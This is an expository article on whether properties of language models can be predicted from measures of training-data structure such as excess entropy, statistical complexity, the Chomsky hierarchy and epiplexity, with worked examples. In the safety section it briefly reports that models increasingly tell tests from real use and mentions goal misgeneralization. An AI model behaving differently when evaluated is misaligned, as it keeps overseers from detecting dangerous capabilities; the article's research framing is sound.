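# Predicting What Models Learn from the Complexity of Their Training Data

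## What is being predicted, and from what

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers choose the text and the training procedure, but they don't directly specify the model's abilities and mostly discover them by testing the finished model. Some machine learning researchers study whether they can predict properties of a model from its dataset alone, before training it. The proposed methods use measures of how much structure the data contain, including statistical complexity, excess entropy, position in the Chomsky hierarchy, and a recent measure called epiplexity.

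A toy dataset might contain a million strings of correctly nested round brackets, none longer than forty symbols. Before training a model on it, we might try to predict whether the model will keep a running count of open brackets, whether it will correctly close a string of two hundred symbols, and how long it will have to train before it closes brackets correctly at all. We would have to base these predictions only on the strings and whatever numbers we can compute from them.

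*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of a training system: the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the task and the learning rule. All four can be inspected, but they interact in complicated ways and nobody has a simple description of natural data, which makes it hard to predict what a model will learn. One of the paper's open problems is to determine which minimal statistics of the data belong in a predictive theory of what a model learns, and whether those statistics change between models or between stages of training.

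### How a model learns from data

Current language models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly running examples through the network and adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong.

The text enters as tokens, which are words or chunks of words (in the toy case, single brackets). In next-token prediction the model assigns a probability to every possible token at each position, given the tokens before it. The training procedure then compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. If the model gave that token a probability of $q$, the penalty is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a probability of one eighth costs 3, and full confidence in the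 right answer costs nothing. The average penalty over a text of $N$ tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

In information theory, the individual penalty is called surprisal. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates Shannon's result that the expected surprisal under the true probabilities, called the entropy, is a lower bound on the average length of a code for the data. The average loss therefore cannot fall below the entropy. Where a bracket string is equally likely to open a new pair or close an old one, no model, whatever its size, can average less than 1 bit of loss. Training can remove only the loss above the entropy, and a loss close to the entropy does not show how the model reached it.

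Developers train models in stages. Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, starts with random weights and trains the network on a very large and varied collection of text to produce a base model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as answering medical questions or refusing dangerous requests. Predicting the outcome from the data is a somewhat different problem at each stage, because fine-tuning starts with a network that has already been trained. A measure of the fine-tuning set alone therefore leaves out much of what determines the result.

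### Inside a transformer

Most of these networks share an architecture, the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a standard account of it. At each token position the network holds a long list of numbers, a vector, which passes upward through the layers. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Writing $h_{\ell}$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling steps,

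$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

where $h'_{\ell}$ is the stream once the attention term is in. The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, and these are the parts that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with key vectors at the positions available to it. The comparison yields a set of weights, and the head writes the correspondingly weighted mix of information from those positions into the stream. The other term comes from a multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms each position separately. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each part contributed to a given output.

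A circuit is a set of such parts, with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. In the best-known example, one attention head marks each position with the token that came just before it. A second, the induction head, uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. If "Captain Marlow" appears early in a story, the circuit raises the probability of "Marlow" the next time "Captain" comes up.

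To find out what a network represents, researchers often fit a linear probe. They record the activations, which are the numbers in the residual stream, while the model processes many inputs. Then they look for a weighted sum of those numbers that matches some quantity. For the bracket model, the quantity could be the count of open brackets. If the weighted sum still gives the right count on fresh strings, the count is present in the activations in an easily readable form. Barez and colleagues warn that probing only tests what one can decode from a network, and that a claim about mechanism also requires changing the activations along the direction the probe found and checking whether the model's output changes with them.

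### Three things to predict

The questions about the bracket model have different kinds of answer, and evidence on one of them may be worth little on the others.

The question about the running count is about which quantities the model represents internally and how they are arranged geometrically. Shai (2024), in *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety*, asks what computational structure next-token training builds into a model. In the hidden Markov experiments that grew out of that question, researchers derive a geometry from the source of the data and then look for it in the activations. Such a prediction is rather specific, because researchers can look for the predicted shape and fail to find it.

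Whether the model can close a string of two hundred brackets depends on how well it generalizes. Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution. Out-of-distribution generalization is performance on tasks or inputs from a different distribution, such as strings longer than any in the training set. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues lists two ways this can fail. In an out-of-distribution failure, the system stops performing its function under conditions absent from its training. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that fits the training data but applies it wrongly to new data. Goal misgeneralization is more worrying for safety because the system may still competently pursue the wrong goal.

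Training data often don't determine how a model will generalize. One bracket model might count brackets, while another might store a large table of patterns that covers every string up to forty symbols. The two could have identical training losses but behave completely differently on strings of two hundred symbols. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, treat this underspecification as the central difficulty, and attribute such differences in generalization to differences in the models' internal algorithms and representations. If they are right, predicting a model's representations is also a step toward predicting how it generalizes.

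It would not be the whole way, even for data that do determine a unique best solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues borrow an argument from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning that Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian inference. Compare a simple solution with a complex one that has a slightly lower loss. Let $\delta$ be the difference in loss per example, and $d$ the difference in complexity, as measured by a quantity known as the local learning coefficient. Leaving out smaller terms, a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples prefers the simple, less accurate solution for as long as

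$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{d}{\delta}$$

With a complexity difference of 10, a loss difference of 0.01 bits and logarithms to base 2, the preference switches at about 13,700 examples. With fewer examples, the learner favours something its designers did not ask for, even though the data specify what they did ask for. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss, rather than by Bayesian updating, so the argument shows that this could happen but not how often it does. The possibility is still a problem for any measure that describes the best possible predictor of the data, because the trained model may be a different predictor.

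Simplex (2025), a research organisation that studies the internal representations of neural networks, expects the training data to determine most of what a model does on inputs like those data, but expects its behaviour on other inputs to depend on the details of the architecture too. If so, a measure of the data alone would probably predict representations and in-distribution behaviour better than generalization to unfamiliar inputs.

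The remaining quantity to predict is the number of training steps or tokens before a capability emerges. Researchers call a capability emergent when it appears abruptly, during training or as models grow, while the overall loss improves smoothly. This can happen because the loss averages over every token, so an ability that matters for only a few tokens can appear without changing the average much. Predicting when an ability will appear requires a criterion for when it has appeared. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) uses the first moment at which a model's behaviour crosses a fixed threshold. It rejects thresholds set as a fraction of the run's own best score, because that score isn't known until the run is over.

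Measures of structure can tell us how much a model learns without telling us what the learned material does. Finzi and colleagues intend epiplexity to quantify the structural information that a model extracts from data, whether or not that structure is relevant to any particular later task, and they say that it does not guarantee out-of-distribution generalization. Two datasets could score the same and yield models with quite different abilities. So a measure might reliably predict how much a model learns but not whether the bracket model counts.

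### Forecasting and describing

A measure counts as a forecast only if someone computes it before the training run and then checks it against the result. A number calculated from a finished run describes that run, even if it closely tracks what the model can do. The two are easy to confuse in practice because a paper may report the same correlation coefficient for both.

For artificial data the line is usually clear, because whoever wrote the rules that generate the strings can often calculate a measure from those rules without using a network. No one has such rules for English, so researchers have to estimate its structure from samples, and some of the best estimators are themselves neural networks. Epiplexity is a borderline case because its practical estimates come from the loss curves of networks trained on the data in question. If the estimate comes from the same network whose abilities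 are to be explained, it only describes that network. If it comes from a small network and is tested on a larger one trained later, it can count as a forecast, although making it still requires some training.

Howe works with signals that appear partway through a training run, and sets strict requirements for calling a prediction a forecast. It should give the time when the capability will arrive, in advance and with a calibrated margin of error. Its lead time should be reported with a known false alarm rate, which requires runs in which the capability never arrives. The prediction rule should also be frozen, then tested blind on new runs. Howe calls a rule that triggers just as the capability appears a nowcast. Such a rule may rank a set of runs perfectly and still give no useful warning.

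These are good standards for predictions from data too, but the signals come from the model being trained. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also uses signals from the model. It tries to predict the learning curve of one task from the similarity between the model's internal representation of that task and its representations of others. Such methods could help a developer decide whether to stop a run, but not with the earlier choice of dataset.

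A measure computed from the data alone gives one number per dataset, regardless of the architecture or the random initial weights, so it can't predict differences between two runs on identical data. A fair test therefore compares many datasets, holds the rest of the training setup fixed or states how it varies, and checks whether the measure predicts better than a simple one such as dataset size. It also matters who chose the measure and when, because with half a dozen candidates available, one of them will probably match any given set of results after the fact.

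### Why safety researchers want such forecasts

Developers usually learn what a model can do by testing it after training, but this has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A forecast from the training data would not depend on how the model behaves during testing.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a more basic reason for predicting what models learn from their data. They define alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants, and they point out that most alignment techniques work by changing the training data, such as by selecting examples for fine-tuning or rewarding the outputs that people prefer. The data shape the model's internal structure, which determines how it behaves in situations nobody tested. Unless developers understand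 these links, they have little basis for confidence that a model has acquired the values they intended.

Simplex's research programme, as described in its funding proposal, aims to connect the structure of training data with model internals and behaviour. The group's stated mission is to develop a principled science of the representations and emergent behaviours of AI systems. Its founders are Adam Shai, who came from experimental neuroscience, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist. Shai told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that AI models are grown more than engineered, because people set the conditions for growth but do not control its path.

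*Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a 2026 research agenda, aims directly at behaviour. It proposes to describe a model by a few interpretable variables, such as goals and motivations, and to predict how these change over training. One of its working assumptions is that training information alone is enough, without measuring the trained model. Training information here includes the architecture and optimiser as well as the data, which is more than a complexity measure uses. The eventual goal is to predict how a model will act after an untried sequence of training stages. Simon and colleagues want a mature theory to provide predictive tools for designing datasets and rigorous foundations for safety work, and add that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly.

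Some people doubt that this effort is necessary or feasible. Machine learning has come this far with very little theory of how data shape generalization, and trial and error may continue to be enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond by comparing machine learning to the steam engine, which tinkerers built and improved until higher pressures and temperatures caused fatal accidents and making engines safe required thermodynamics. They concede more to the objection that the problem is intractable, acknowledging that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

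## How the complexity of a source is measured

Most measures that researchers compute from training data are older than language models and come from information theory, physics and the theory of computation. Many describe a source, the random process that produces the sequences, rather than any one sequence. They usually assume that the source is stationary, meaning that a given block of symbols is equally likely at every position, which is only roughly true of real text.

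Measuring the complexity of a source takes more than a single scale of unpredictability. A fair coin is as unpredictable as a binary source can be, but its best predictor is trivial, because it always assigns each outcome a probability of one half and uses no past symbols. A strictly alternating sequence of 0s and 1s is perfectly predictable, and its predictor needs only the last symbol. Neither source has much structure, although they are at opposite ends of the randomness scale. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, therefore treat randomness and structure as separate quantities, and reject measures that define structure simply as the opposite of disorder.

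### Entropy rate and excess entropy

The entropy of a random quantity $X$, in bits, is

$$H[X] = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Let $H(L)$ be the entropy of a block of $L$ consecutive symbols, with $H(0)=0$. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, study how this quantity grows as the blocks get longer. The $L$-th symbol adds

$$h(L) = H(L) - H(L-1)$$

which is the average uncertainty about a symbol for an observer who has seen the $L-1$ symbols before it. Seeing more of the past can't increase that uncertainty on average, so $h(L)$ falls or stays level as $L$ grows. Its limit is the entropy rate, $h$, which is the floor under a language model's average loss.

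$H(L)/L$ converges to the same limit, but more slowly. Both estimates are too high when the blocks are short, because any regularity longer than a block looks like randomness.

The excess entropy adds up these overestimates:

$$E = \sum_{L=1}^{\infty}\,[\,h(L)-h\,]$$

If $E$ is finite, the block entropy approaches the straight line $E + hL$, so $E$ is also the point where that line meets the vertical axis. It has a third form as well, the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future:

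$$E = I[\text{past};\text{future}]$$

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. Crutchfield and Feldman also describe $E$ as the total extra surprise, in bits, that an observer finds in the symbols after losing track of the source and having to start again. Other authors call the same quantity predictive information, stored information or effective measure complexity.

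### Causal states and statistical complexity

Excess entropy measures how much the past reveals about the future, but not what a predictor would have to store in order to use that information. For this, Shalizi and Crutchfield sort pasts into groups. Two pasts belong to the same group if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$P(\text{future}\mid \text{past}_1) = P(\text{future}\mid \text{past}_2)$$

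Each group is a causal state. A predictor can do as well with only the current causal state as with the entire past. The current state and the next symbol together determine the next state, so the predictor can track the state by updating it after each symbol. The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states, the probability of each symbol in each state, and the transition that follows each symbol.

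The statistical complexity is the entropy of the distribution over causal states, where $\pi_i$ is the share of time the source spends in state $i$:

$$C = -\sum_i \pi_i \log_2 \pi_i$$

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no set of states predicts better than the causal states, and that any other set that predicts equally well has at least as much entropy. If it has exactly as much, it is the same set with different labels, except on pasts that have probability zero. $C$ can therefore count as a property of the source and not only of one way of modelling it. The proof applies to predicting futures of every length. A predictor that only has to guess the next few symbols can sometimes merge causal states and use less memory.

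Excess entropy never exceeds statistical complexity. The exact relation is

$$E = C - H[\text{state}\mid\text{future}]$$

The subtracted term is the uncertainty about the present state that would remain even if the entire future were known. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) calls it the crypticity of the source. It measures how much an optimal predictor has to remember beyond the information that the past and future share.

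### Four sources worked by hand

The Golden Mean source produces binary sequences that never contain two 0s in a row. The Even source produces binary sequences in which every run of 1s between 0s has even length. In the standard versions, 0 and 1 are equally likely whenever the rule allows both.

Both epsilon-machines have two states. In the state F, for free, the source emits 0 or 1 with probability one half each. In the state M, for must, it emits a 1 with certainty and returns to F. The machines differ only in which symbol leads from F to M:

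- In the Golden Mean source, a 0 leads to M, because another 0 may not follow. A 1 leaves the source in F.
- In the Even source, a 1 leads to M, because the run now has odd length and needs another 1. A 0 leaves the source in F.

The source enters M only from F, and does so half the time. So M is half as common as F, which gives $\pi_F = 2/3$ and $\pi_M = 1/3$. The statistical complexity is then

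$$C = \tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3 = \log_2 3 - \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}$$

The next symbol carries 1 bit of uncertainty in F and none in M, so the entropy rate is

$$h = \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0 = \tfrac{2}{3} \text{ bit per symbol}$$

The two sources have the same $C$ and the same $h$ because neither quantity depends on which symbol leads to M. Their excess entropies differ because their future symbols carry different amounts of information about the present state.

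The Even source is currently in state F if an even number of 1s come before the next 0, and in state M if the number is odd. The future therefore determines the present state, so the crypticity is zero and $E = C \approx 0.918$ bits.

For the Golden Mean source, look at the next symbol. If it is a 0, which happens a third of the time, the source must be in F. If it is a 1, it could have come from F, with probability $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{3}$, or from M, also with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}$. Either way the source is in F afterwards, so nothing later in the sequence can tell the two cases apart. Two thirds of the time, then, a full bit of uncertainty remains:

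$$E = C - \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 = \log_2 3 - \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.252 \text{ bits}$$

All pasts of a fair coin give the same probabilities for future flips, so the coin has one causal state, and both $C$ and $E$ are zero. The alternating sequence has two equally common states, one after each symbol, so $C$ is 1 bit. Each state leads to a different future, so $E$ is also 1 bit.

| Source | Causal states | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Statistical complexity (bits) | Excess entropy (bits) |
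|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating 0s and 1s | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Golden Mean | 2 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| Even | 2 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

The block entropies give the same result. In both the Golden Mean and the Even source, single symbols have an entropy of 0.918 bits, which is 0.252 above the entropy rate. For the Golden Mean source, knowing one previous symbol lowers the estimate exactly to the entropy rate of 0.667, so the sum that defines $E$ has a single term. For the Even source, the estimates are 0.918, 0.874 and 0.792 for blocks of one, two and three symbols, and they keep falling without ever reaching 0.667. No fixed window is always sufficient, because when a window contains only 1s, it is impossible to tell whether the length of the run so far is odd or even. After three terms the sum is only 0.585 bits, compared with its final value of 0.918.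 Even a careful numerical calculation can fall slightly short, as when Crutchfield and Feldman reported 0.902 bits for this source, where the exact formula given by Mahoney and colleagues yields 0.918.

### Sources that the numbers describe badly

Another source, which Crutchfield and Feldman build from triples, also has an entropy rate of 2/3. It emits two fair coin tosses and then a third symbol, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match, so two of every three symbols are random. But its excess entropy is 2 bits, about eight times that of the Golden Mean source. Any measure calculated from the entropy rate alone would give all three sources the same score. Crutchfield and Feldman reject several published complexity measures because they depend only on the entropy rate.

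Excess entropy also fails to capture some differences between sources. Every sequence that repeats with period 5 has an excess entropy of $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. But an observer who knows the repeating block needs 2.4 symbols on average to find their place in it if the block is 11000, and 3.2 if it is 10101. Crutchfield and Feldman propose another measure, transient information, to capture how difficult it is to synchronise with a source in this way.

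The most troublesome case is the simple nondeterministic source, which has only three hidden states and an excess entropy of about 0.147 bits, less than any source in the table except the coin. Its transition probabilities imply that the chance of a 1 is 0 immediately after a 1, then 1/4 after one 0, 1/3 after two, 3/8 after three, and so on towards 1/2. Because every count of 0s implies a different probability, an optimal predictor has to keep counting, and the source has infinitely many causal states. A source with few hidden states and low excess entropy can therefore still require a large predictor.

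### How predictive information grows

For some sources $E$ is infinite, so it is more useful to measure how quickly the information grows. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define the predictive information $I_{\text{pred}}(N)$ as the mutual information between $N$ observed symbols and the entire future. It equals the block entropy minus the linear term $hN$. This difference always grows more slowly than $N$, so the share of the data that helps with prediction shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows.

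They illustrate the possible growth rates with three simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, where each spin points up or down and so counts as a binary digit. The strength of one spin's influence on another is called the coupling. In the first chain, the coupling between neighbouring spins was fixed. In the second, it changed to a new random value every 400,000 spins. The third also had random couplings, but they linked distant spins as well as neighbours. The total entropies of the three chains all grew in a straight line and looked much alike, but the predictive information behaved differently in each.

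**Bounded growth.** With the coupling fixed, the predictive information levelled off at a constant. This happens when only a limited amount of information from the past helps predict the future, as in a periodic sequence or one where only the last few symbols matter. All four sources in the table are of this kind. An observer who already knows the rule soon learns everything from the past that helps with prediction.

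**Logarithmic growth.** In the chain with a changing coupling between neighbours, longer observation gave a better estimate of the current coupling, and the predictive information grew with the logarithm of $N$. In general, if the source follows a known type of rule with $K$ unknown parameters,

$$I_{\text{pred}}(N) \approx \frac{K}{2}\log_2 N$$

A coin of unknown bias has $K=1$. A thousand tosses give about 5 bits of predictive information, and a million give about 10. The factor of one half arises because the error in the estimated bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses.

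**Power-law growth.** In the chain with long-range couplings, there were always weaker influences left to discover, and the predictive information grew as $N^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Bialek and colleagues associate this class with problems where no fixed list of parameters is enough and the learner builds a more detailed description as data arrive. In their example, the learner estimates a smooth probability curve of unknown shape. This is like drawing a histogram whose bins get narrower with more data, and the predictive information grows as $\sqrt{N}$.

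These growth rates also determine how fast an ideal learner improves, because the learner's loss above the entropy rate after $N$ symbols is the slope of $I_{\text{pred}}(N)$. This excess loss falls as $1/N$ when $I_{\text{pred}}(N)$ grows logarithmically, and more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{N}$, when it grows as $\sqrt{N}$.

English may belong to the power-law class. Claude Shannon asked native speakers to guess the next letter of a text, and Hilberg's later reanalysis found a component growing roughly as $\sqrt{N}$. Ebeling and Pöschel found the same pattern in the letter statistics of long books such as *Moby Dick*. Bialek and colleagues call this evidence a hint and suggest repeating Shannon's experiment with longer passages.

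The growth class alone doesn't identify the cause. The Thue-Morse sequence, made by repeatedly replacing each 0 with 01 and each 1 with 10, has no unknown parameters and an entropy rate of zero. Its excess entropy still grows logarithmically with block length, because the pattern nests within itself at every scale. We can also infer little about small datasets from the growth class. If we take the formulas at face value, a source with 1,000 unknown parameters has more predictive information than a source whose predictive information is exactly $\sqrt{N}$, until $N$ reaches about 190 million.

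Bialek and colleagues argue that only the part that grows without limit should count as complexity. Re-encoding the data locally, for example by mixing neighbouring symbols, can change a constant term but leaves the growing part the same. By that standard, all four sources in the table are equally simple. The standard is reasonable for comparing English with a spin chain, but it discards the differences that matter for small artificial sources.

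### The Chomsky hierarchy

The theory of computation instead ranks sources by which strings they allow. A formal language is a set of strings, and a machine recognizes the language if it accepts all of those strings and no others. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages by the kind of memory such a machine needs. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) gives an example language for each level and uses the hierarchy to predict which neural networks will generalize to longer inputs.

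| Level | Simplest sufficient machine | Memory | Example language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state automaton | A fixed, finite number of states | Some 0s followed by some 1s |
| Context-free | Push-down automaton | States plus an unlimited stack, readable only at the top | Palindromes |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | States plus a tape of limited length, readable anywhere | Any word written twice |
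| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | States plus an unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

A machine can check a palindrome by putting the first half on the stack and taking symbols off as it reads the second half. This works because the stack returns the symbols in reverse order. Checking a word written twice requires them in their original order, which a single stack can't supply. Each level in the table includes all the languages of the levels above it, so every regular language is also context-free.

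The Golden Mean and Even sources are both regular, because a machine with a few states can reject every string that either source forbids. The hierarchy therefore puts them in the same class as each other, the fair coin and the alternating sequence. A finer classification would separate the Golden Mean and Even sources, because the Golden Mean rule forbids a single block, 00, while the Even rule forbids infinitely many (010, 01110, 0111110 and so on).

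The hierarchy also ignores probabilities, so it can disagree with the information measures about which source is more complex. One example is a source that produces an endless stream of correctly nested round brackets. It opens a bracket whenever none is open, and otherwise opens another with probability 0.1 or closes one with probability 0.9. Its strings are not regular, because the nesting can go arbitrarily deep and a recogniser therefore needs an unbounded counter. But deep nesting is so rare that the statistical complexity is only about 1.3 bits.

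A level in the Chomsky hierarchy belongs to the rule the researcher has in mind, not to the dataset. If no bracket string in a dataset is longer than forty symbols, the nesting never goes deeper than twenty, and a finite-state machine can recognise the whole dataset.

### Measures for a single string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest computer program that prints $x$ and then stops:

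$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : p \text{ prints } x\,\}$$

The choice of programming language changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. A million digits of $\pi$ have low complexity because a short program generates them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because usually no program that generates them is much shorter than one that lists them all.

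Kolmogorov complexity therefore measures randomness much more than structure. Shalizi and Crutchfield list other drawbacks. The program must reproduce the string exactly, including any noise, and the measure does not count the time or storage the program needs. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, which means that no program can calculate it for every string.

Sophistication tries to isolate the structured part. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) explains it as the complexity of a set of strings in which $x$ is a typical member. One describes $x$ in two steps, first giving a set $S$ that contains it and then saying which member of $S$ it is, which takes about $\log_2|S|$ bits. The sophistication is the complexity of the simplest set for which the two-step description is nearly as short as the best possible one:

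$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x) = \min_{S \ni x}\{\,K(S) : K(S) + \log_2|S| \le K(x) + c\,\}$$

Here $c$ is the permitted waste in bits. For a long string of coin tosses, $S$ can be the set of all strings of that length, which is very simple to describe. For an alternating string, $S$ can contain just that string, which is also simple. Both strings have low sophistication, which matches the low statistical complexity of their sources. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) describes sophistication as the cleanest available way to separate interesting information from random information. However, its value can be unstable when $c$ changes, so a variant called coarse sophistication adds a penalty for $c$.

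Lempel-Ziv complexity is much easier to apply. It is the number of phrases an algorithm produces when it reads a string from left to right and cuts it up. The algorithm extends each phrase for as long as the same run of symbols also begins earlier in the string, and cuts just after the first symbol that breaks the match. An alternating string of any length above two has three phrases: 0, 1 and the rest, which repeats what came before. The sixteen symbols 0001101001000101 break into six phrases: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101.

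For a well-behaved source, the number of phrases in a string of length $n$, multiplied by $\log_2 n / n$, approaches the entropy rate as $n$ grows. Lempel-Ziv complexity is therefore a practical estimate of randomness. It is highest for coin tosses, and on long samples it can't distinguish the Golden Mean source from the Even source.

### Which measures can be computed

For a finite-state source with known rules, one can often calculate the entropy rate and statistical complexity exactly, as above. For a long time, excess entropy was harder to calculate. According to Mahoney and colleagues, there was no general formula in terms of causal states until researchers had the idea of building a second machine that reads the sequence backwards. The excess entropy is the mutual information between the states of the two machines.

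Researchers working from samples can only estimate these quantities. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove their theorems for an observer who knows the exact probability of every block, and in 1999 they said a theory of the errors from finite data was still under way. The main obstacle is the number of possible blocks. There are about a million binary blocks of length 20, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion blocks of length three, and most of them will never occur in any dataset. Short blocks also make a source look more random than it is, while small samples make it look too regular because they miss many of the blocks that could have occurred.

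A computer can quickly find the exact Lempel-Ziv complexity of any string. For Kolmogorov complexity, the combined size of a compressed file and its decompression program gives an upper limit. Better compression lowers this limit, but in general there is no way to tell how far it is from the true value. *Meaningful Information* proves that no program computes sophistication, and *m-sophistication* (2010) proves that no program can approximate the coarse version from above or from below, even with a very large margin of error. Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem by defining epiplexity using only programs that run within a fixed limit on computation.

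A mathematician can often prove a language's Chomsky level from its grammar, but no finite sample of strings can determine the level, because every finite set of strings is regular.

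## Theory of what a predictor must store

The measures above are properties of a source. To use one to predict what is inside a neural network, we need a reason to expect that a network trained on the source will contain the structure the measure counts. There is a proof of this for an ideal predictor, and a newer, less settled theory, built around epiplexity, for a predictor with limited computing time.

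### What an ideal predictor keeps

A predictor that doesn't remember the whole past has to sort pasts into groups and base its predictions on the current group. For example, it might group pasts by their last three symbols. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no grouping predicts better than the causal states, and that any grouping that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory. If $R$ is the current group in such a grouping, then $H[R] \ge C$.

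The proof uses the fact that grouping pasts from different causal states mixes different distributions, which always increases the predictor's average uncertainty. In the Even source, the next symbol is a fair coin toss in state F and certainly a 1 in state M. A predictor that groups the two states together has to give a 1 the probability 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about each symbol. Keeping the states apart lowers the average to 0.667 bits. A grouping that loses no accuracy can therefore split causal states but can't mix them.

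Splitting adds memory without improving the predictions. A predictor of the Even source could split F according to whether the last symbol was 0 or 1. It would then have three equally common groups, with an entropy of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits, and would predict exactly as well as the two-state machine, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits.

This result implies that if a neural network's internal state supports optimal prediction of the whole future, that state must determine the causal state, so a researcher could in principle recover the causal state from the activations. This is only a minimum, since the network may also store any number of distinctions that don't help prediction. The theorems also don't specify a geometry, since the activations for two causal states could lie anywhere as long as they differ.

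Excess entropy gives a weaker minimum, because $E \le C \le H[R]$ for every optimal grouping. Shalizi and Crutchfield give the exact gap for sources whose causal states correspond one-to-one with blocks of the last $r$ symbols:

$$C = E + rh$$

In the Golden Mean source, the last symbol alone identifies the state, so $r=1$ and $C = 0.2516 + 0.6667 = 0.9183$ bits. The excess entropy, 0.2516 bits, is about 27% of the memory the predictor needs.

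### Where a trained network departs from the ideal

The theorems are about predicting futures of every length, while next-token training scores a model on one symbol at a time. This difference can matter in the source built from triples, where two fair coin tosses come before a symbol that shows whether they differ. The first toss doesn't affect the odds of the second, so after the first toss, a model can predict the next symbol equally well without storing whether the first was 0 or 1.

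A recurrent network has to keep the distinction anyway, because it carries forward only a single running summary, which it updates after each symbol. Without the distinction, it would get the third symbol wrong half the time. But a transformer can look back at earlier positions in its context and compare the two tosses when it needs the answer. The theorems therefore don't imply that a transformer must represent the causal state at every position, and we need experiments to find out whether it does.

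The assumptions of a stationary source and exactly known probabilities fail more clearly. Text isn't stationary, since a document has a beginning and may change subject halfway through, and a network can't know the probabilities exactly because it sees only a finite sample of documents. Shalizi and Crutchfield thought most of the results could easily be extended formally to non-stationary sources, but questioned how much the extended results would mean.

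Real networks are also not optimal, and the theorems give no guarantee for a predictor that is only close to optimal. Such a predictor can need far fewer states. The optimal predictor for the simple nondeterministic source has to keep counting 0s, but the chance of a 1 is already about 0.45 after ten 0s and never exceeds 0.5. A network that stopped counting at ten would have nearly the same loss, with eleven states instead of infinitely many. Shalizi and Crutchfield imagine a series of the best machines for each level of accuracy, from a single state up to the full epsilon-machine, and leave its general shape as an open problem.

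The assumption that matters most for large models is that the predictor has unlimited computation. Statistical complexity measures the memory a predictor needs but not the computation it needs to infer the source's current state. For some sources, that inference is infeasible on any practical computer.

### Adding a time limit

Finzi and colleagues include the time limit in the definition. They consider only programs that can, within $T$ steps, calculate the probability of any possible dataset and also generate a random dataset with those probabilities. Let $X$ be the dataset, treated as a random quantity, and let $|P|$ be the length of program $P$ in bits. The best program is the one with the smallest combined cost:

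$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\left\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help. It is the cross-entropy loss added up over the whole dataset instead of averaged per token. The two parts of the minimum are the epiplexity $S_T$ and the time-bounded entropy $H_T$:

$$S_T(X) = |P^{*}|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^{*}(X)}\right]$$

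A longer program reduces the total length only if it saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the program. For the Even source, a program that treats every symbol as a coin toss uses 1 bit per symbol, and a program that tracks the two states uses 2/3 of a bit. If tracking the states makes the program 300 bits longer, it reduces the total only for datasets of more than 900 symbols. The epiplexity is therefore 300 bits higher for a dataset above that size than for one below it. Epiplexity thus depends on the amount of data as well as on the source.

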